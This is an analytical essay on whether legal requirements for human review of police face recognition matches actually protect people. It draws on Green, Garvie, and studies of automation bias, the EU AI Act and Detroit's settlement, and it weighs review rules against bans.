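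A rough calculation connects the two claims. Suppose police would act on every match if there were no review rule, and with a rule they act only on matches that a reviewer confirms. If reviewers confirm a share *m* of false matches, and the rule multiplies the number of searches by *k*, then the number of false matches police act on is *m* × *k* times what it was before. Reviewers who confirm 30% of false matches reduce the total harm unless the rule more than triples the use of the technology. If they confirm 80%, a 25% increase in use is enough to cancel the benefit. (This assumes that the extra searches produce false matches at the same rate as the others.)

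Whether required review protects people also depends on what would have happened without the rule. If legislators would otherwise have banned the technology, every false match that a reviewer confirms is a harm that a ban would have prevented. Much of the dispute is about which alternative to compare the rule with.

### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven, including Washington State's face recognition law, call for "meaningful" human input. Most of the documents aren't about face recognition, and ten concern tools that predict things like reoffending or child neglect.

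His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments allow risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. People can't reliably do this.
3. The condition therefore lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms without protecting anyone from the flaws.
4. It also lets agency leaders and vendors blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

Green cites a lot of evidence that human reviewers can't do the job. People defer to automated systems, and training reduces this tendency without removing it. Explanations of an algorithm's output have sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favor release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also points out that agencies buy algorithms because they outperform the staff, and then ask the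 same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes.

Most of this evidence concerns predictions, which are harder to check than face matches. When a judge detains someone, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. With face matching, an agency can test reviewers on pairs of photographs where it knows the right answer, and choose those who do well. The good results of forensic examiners and super-recognisers therefore weaken Green's claim for selected reviewers, while the poor results of passport officers support it for staff whose only preparation is job experience or a training course. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

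His most relevant evidence comes from London, where police judged a live system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Officers could produce that figure while still catching half the errors. Suppose that 20 of 100 alerts are right, and officers accept all 20 along with 40 of the 80 false ones. They accept 60 alerts, three times the number that are right. Their review spares 40 people a stop, but two-thirds of the matches they confirm are wrong. Whether this should count as protection depends on what police may do to the 40 people wrongly confirmed as matches.

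The obvious reply to Green is that having no review would be worse. If police are going to use the system anyway, that is usually right, because even a mediocre reviewer rejects some false matches. But review can do more harm than good when it replaces evidence that would have exposed a mistake. A magistrate may take "verified by two examiners" more seriously than "the software returned this face", and a detective may feel less need to check an alibi.

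### What the reviewer is there to do

Green treats oversight mainly as a way to catch errors and exercise discretion. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that lawmakers may expect a human to play many different roles, and want lawmakers to choose among these deliberately. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it, they argue, when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human to the process. Crootof and colleagues would rather regulate the human and the machine as one system.

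Applied to a face match, the choice of role makes a big difference to what a law should require:

| If the reviewer is there to | the law should require | Do existing rules do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Catch false matches | A minimum score on a realistic test | No |
| Slow the process down | Further steps or a delay before police act | Detroit's settlement does, through its approvals |
| Take responsibility | A named person with the time, information and power to refuse | Partly, since the AI Act requires logs to name the reviewers |
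| Answer the suspect's challenge | Written reasons that the defence can see | Rarely |
| Reassure the public | Only that a reviewer exists | Yes, wherever there is a review rule |

The roles of a human reviewer can conflict. Slowing police down is useful before an arrest, but the recital to the EU's two-person rule says that review should not cause unnecessary delay. A reviewer who is very good at matching faces but keeps no written record may catch many errors and still be of no use to a defence lawyer. If a law doesn't state the reviewer's role, an agency whose reviewer misses an obvious false match can claim that the reviewer had a different one.

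### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the people who chose it.

Green's example is the aftermath of Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit. The police chief and representatives of all three companies that had produced the face recognition system blamed the people who used it. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible, because they had decided to use a poorly tested technology, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in a city with a large Black majority.

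He is right that only people low in the organisation were disciplined. But the detective had withheld facts from the magistrate, and no vendor made the detective do that. The idea of a crumple zone fits the analyst better. Somebody gave the analyst a blurry still and hundreds of similar faces, apparently without checking whether the analyst was good at comparing them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called "tracing", under which responsibility belongs to a human who understood the system and could influence what it did. By that standard, a reviewer who has seven seconds to check an alert and no power to reject it isn't responsible for confirming it, but a chief who set up the procedure might be. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and warns lawmakers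 against "scapegoating".

Virginia's expired law and Detroit's directive both penalise individuals who break the rules, but neither punishes a department for assigning the job of reviewing matches to someone who can't match faces. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to those outside it, mainly the organisations that create AI products. For face recognition, the police department would need to share that liability, since it chooses the probe images and the reviewers.

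Defenders of review can reasonably reply that the defence can question a named reviewer more easily than a similarity score. In the Porcha Woodruff case, however, the court knew who had picked her photograph but not how. Knowing the reviewer's name helps a defendant only if the reviewer also had to record reasons and the prosecution has to disclose them.

### Garvie's case against face comparison as a forensic method

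Clare Garvie goes further than Green, arguing that the human reviewer is an additional source of error and may be as much of a problem as the software. Her 2022 report for the Center on Privacy & Technology, *A Forensic Without the Science*, attributes errors in American police use of face recognition to subjective judgement, cognitive bias, poor or manipulated images, and underperforming software.

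In an affidavit for a criminal case, Garvie explains that a single face recognition search involves several human and machine decisions, and that the result may vary widely depending on those decisions. Each decision is also an opportunity for bias, especially when the person making it has no specialised forensic training. She concludes that face recognition is likely an unreliable source of identity evidence. According to a summary by Forensic Resources, she thinks it may be impossible to remove the risk of bias and mistake, because faces themselves contain biasing information.

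In one of Clare Garvie's examples, a suspect's photograph returned no possible hits, so detectives searched with a picture of the actor Woody Harrelson instead. Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L’15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology Continues Groundbreaking Work on Police Facial Recognition* recounts that they chose someone from the resulting list as a match for the suspect, and that police eventually arrested him for petty theft. Because the software had compared the people in the database with Harrelson rather than the suspect, the detectives' "review" was the whole identification.

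Garvie's conclusion that the method itself is unreliable seems right for ordinary police searches, with poor images and untested reviewers. It is too pessimistic about trained examiners, who were seldom both confident and wrong in Phillips and colleagues' test, although that test used pairs of photographs rather than a candidate list. An agency can partly correct the bias she describes by hiding the suspect's name and criminal record from the reviewer, but it can't hide apparent race, sex or age, because they are part of the face.

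Police are allowed to follow up anonymous tips, which are also unreliable, and an officer might fairly compare a match to a tip if police use it only to start looking for evidence. But a false match can contaminate the evidence they gather next, as when a witness picks the same lookalike from a lineup.

### The AI Act and reviewers who know about their own bias

The AI Act addresses overreliance more directly than the American statutes do. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will achieve much as written.

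- The duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of two. The provider controls the screen and the manual, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and the working conditions, all of which affect how much people rely on a system. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can be read as giving deployers a similar duty, although it never mentions automation bias.
- Awareness is easy to fake. A provider may add a paragraph to the manual and consider the job done.
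- Breaches are hard to prove. One wrong decision can't show that someone was biased, since anyone can make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on psychologists, who could look at the working conditions or check timestamps for signs of inattention.

Their last worry is less serious for biometric matches than for most other uses of AI. In hiring, for instance, people may disagree about what a fair decision would have been, so there is no agreed answer to measure bias against. With faces, a regulator could measure bias by running Howard and colleagues' experiment with misleading labels on an agency's own reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement might be the "gold standard", but expect the cost to discourage lawmakers and standards bodies from requiring it for every high-risk system. The requirement could cover only remote biometric identification,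 which the Act already singles out for a second reviewer.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of the opposite mistake. Reviewers who hear constantly about automation bias may start rejecting correct outputs.

Full compliance with Article 14 might not satisfy data protection law. Laux and Ruschemeier infer from the SCHUFA ruling that a decision could count as automated even if the provider and deployer had met their oversight duties.

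### Experiments on whether overseers correct biased outputs

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. Some decided alone, while others saw recommendations from a "fair" system, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one, which used both and strongly favoured men.

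The professionals knew which kind of system they had, and the researchers had told those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as often as others followed the fair system. People deciding alone had slightly favoured women, but decisions made with the generic system disfavoured women. This is evidence against the idea that awareness is enough, since these overseers had a clear warning about their system's particular bias.

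Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, which the researchers describe as algorithm aversion, but the system still shifted their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. A summary of the study by the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

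A more recent study of résumé screening with 528 participants found much closer agreement with the machine. People reproduced the AI's racial bias almost perfectly, according to OwnYourAI's *The Overreliance Trap*. The two results differ on how readily people follow advice. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments since 2020, also finds that simple accounts of algorithm aversion don't fit the evidence. An agency therefore can't assume that its reviewers will be too trusting or too sceptical, and has to measure how readily they follow the system's advice.

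The participants in these experiments didn't compare faces. A reviewer who sees two clearly different noses has better grounds for overruling the software than a banker who suspects that an applicant deserves a loan. But the experiments still give reason to doubt that reviewers will correct a system that produces more false matches for one group than another. As the Court of Appeal recognised in *Bridges*, the police can't find out whether their software is biased just by checking each alert.

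Laux has also argued for "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated. It would require agencies to justify their arrangements, auditors to rotate, and more than one person to make important decisions. He says the two-person rule may guard against bad motives, but that pooling people's knowledge would require a third person. That is true of a majority vote, but it understates the value of a rule that requires both people to agree.

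### Whether the requirement increases use

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review for general readers, finds "limited" evidence that oversight reduces risk but "strong" evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI. Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo found in an online experiment that people initially trusted an AI system more if they heard that humans were still in the decision loop. According to the In-Mind review, people prefer human involvement because they assume a human can explain the decision, take individual circumstances into account, change course if someone objects, and answer for mistakes. They may assume this even when the human has no power to do any of it.

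But these studies measure attitudes, and many involve uses such as medical advice, so they are only indirect evidence of how human review affects a police department's decision to sign a contract.

In February 2025, researchers working for the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, surveyed 3,216 people. Sixty-three per cent were comfortable with police use of face recognition, and 81% agreed that officers should review matches manually. The survey didn't compare people who had heard about a review with people who hadn't, so it can't show whether requiring review makes people more comfortable. One finding suggests that human involvement can make people less comfortable if they don't trust the officer involved. Respondents were least comfortable (61%) with officers scanning people's faces on mobile devices, because many felt that this gave individual officers too much responsibility.

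Legal rules offer more direct evidence that human review can remove or lower obstacles to using the technology. Human review has helped US Homeland Security tools avoid testing requirements, takes British decisions outside the near-ban on automated ones, and counted in favour of the Foodstuffs trial in New Zealand. This may help to explain why Microsoft lobbied for human review laws.

Even if requiring human review removes an obstacle to face recognition, that doesn't prove that use increased. American police ran face searches for years before any state required a review, and a new rule can only restrict a department that already searches without limits. Detroit is the clearest example of how a demanding rule can discourage use. Police there have almost stopped searching since the settlement, but it required much more than a review, so the decline doesn't show what requiring a reviewer's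 approval would have done by itself.

The claim that review requirements increase use of the technology is most convincing for weak rules. A requirement that an agency can meet with almost no effort or expense, but that counts as a safeguard in court or in a risk assessment, makes the technology easier to justify without making it much safer. A study comparing adoption of face recognition among similar police forces with and without a review rule would answer much of the question, but no such study seems to exist.

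### Testing oversight before relying on it

Many critics of human oversight want better proof that it works before anyone relies on it. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that humans should monitor AI only in cases where they have been shown to prevent harm. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports that people have successfully intervened when their self-driving car was getting into danger, and that child welfare experts have corrected bad algorithmic advice. But it also describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

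Walter's rule should add that an agency may not act on a biometric match if reviewers fail the test. Without this addition, an agency could conclude that it should drop the reviewers and act on the software's answer.

Green would require an agency to justify a system before using it. The agency would publish a report on whether the algorithm suits the decision and is trustworthy, with experimental evidence that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. He suggests starting the experiments with members of the public in a laboratory, then testing the actual staff, and continuing to monitor the system once it is in use. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the system could be used. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

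The proposal would suit face matching quite well, although small police forces would struggle with the cost. The experimental evidence is the more valuable half, because public approval protects people less than it seems to. Most respondents to the British survey were comfortable with police face recognition, and a council may approve a system whose mistakes affect a minority of its residents.

### The case for bans and the case for safeguards

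Green doesn't think better oversight could make police face recognition acceptable. He supports a ban, as do many civil society groups, mainly because the police could still identify people wherever there is a camera, even if a reviewer caught every false match. Better oversight would make matters worse in one respect, because it would weaken the most popular objection to the system.

AlgorithmWatch opposes the German search powers on similar grounds, since they would involve the mass collection of faces. Experiments on reviewers do not address this objection, because greater accuracy would make face searches more effective for surveillance.

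People who mainly fear wrongful arrests have a harder choice. A ban would prevent every arrest based on a false face match, but detectives would also lose correct leads and go back to relying more on eyewitnesses, who also make mistakes. How many innocent people a ban would protect depends on how accurate the police are without the software, and nobody has good figures for that either.

On the other side, Perritt, a law professor, argues that face recognition could greatly improve the identification of criminals while reducing wrongful accusations. He dismisses much of the fear of misuse as speculation and rejects bans, proposing disclosure instead so that defendants have a real opportunity to test the technology. Disclosure would help at trial, but many defendants plead guilty before anyone examines the evidence, and Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before a judge threw out the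 identification in his case.

The *Practical Approach to Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition by Law Enforcement* (2025), a report available from a Canadian police governance association, asks policymakers to weigh the risks and benefits of each type of use separately. It distinguishes surveillance from investigation and asks whether police will use the technology for minor crimes. Under this approach, a government could ban live scanning of crowds but allow a search for a murder suspect with strict review. Police and prosecutors tend to want more freedom. The prosecutor in Florence, Kentucky, defended officers' "common sense", and the British government is expanding live facial recognition before it has said who must check a match.

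The ACLU's Maryland branch asks for tighter rules on evidence, while a lawyer at its Michigan branch, which helped negotiate the Detroit settlement, says the right number of searches is zero. These positions don't really conflict, because a group that can't get a ban may still want to protect people from being mistaken for a shoplifter. In Detroit, the rules brought the number of searches much closer to zero than the campaign for a ban had.
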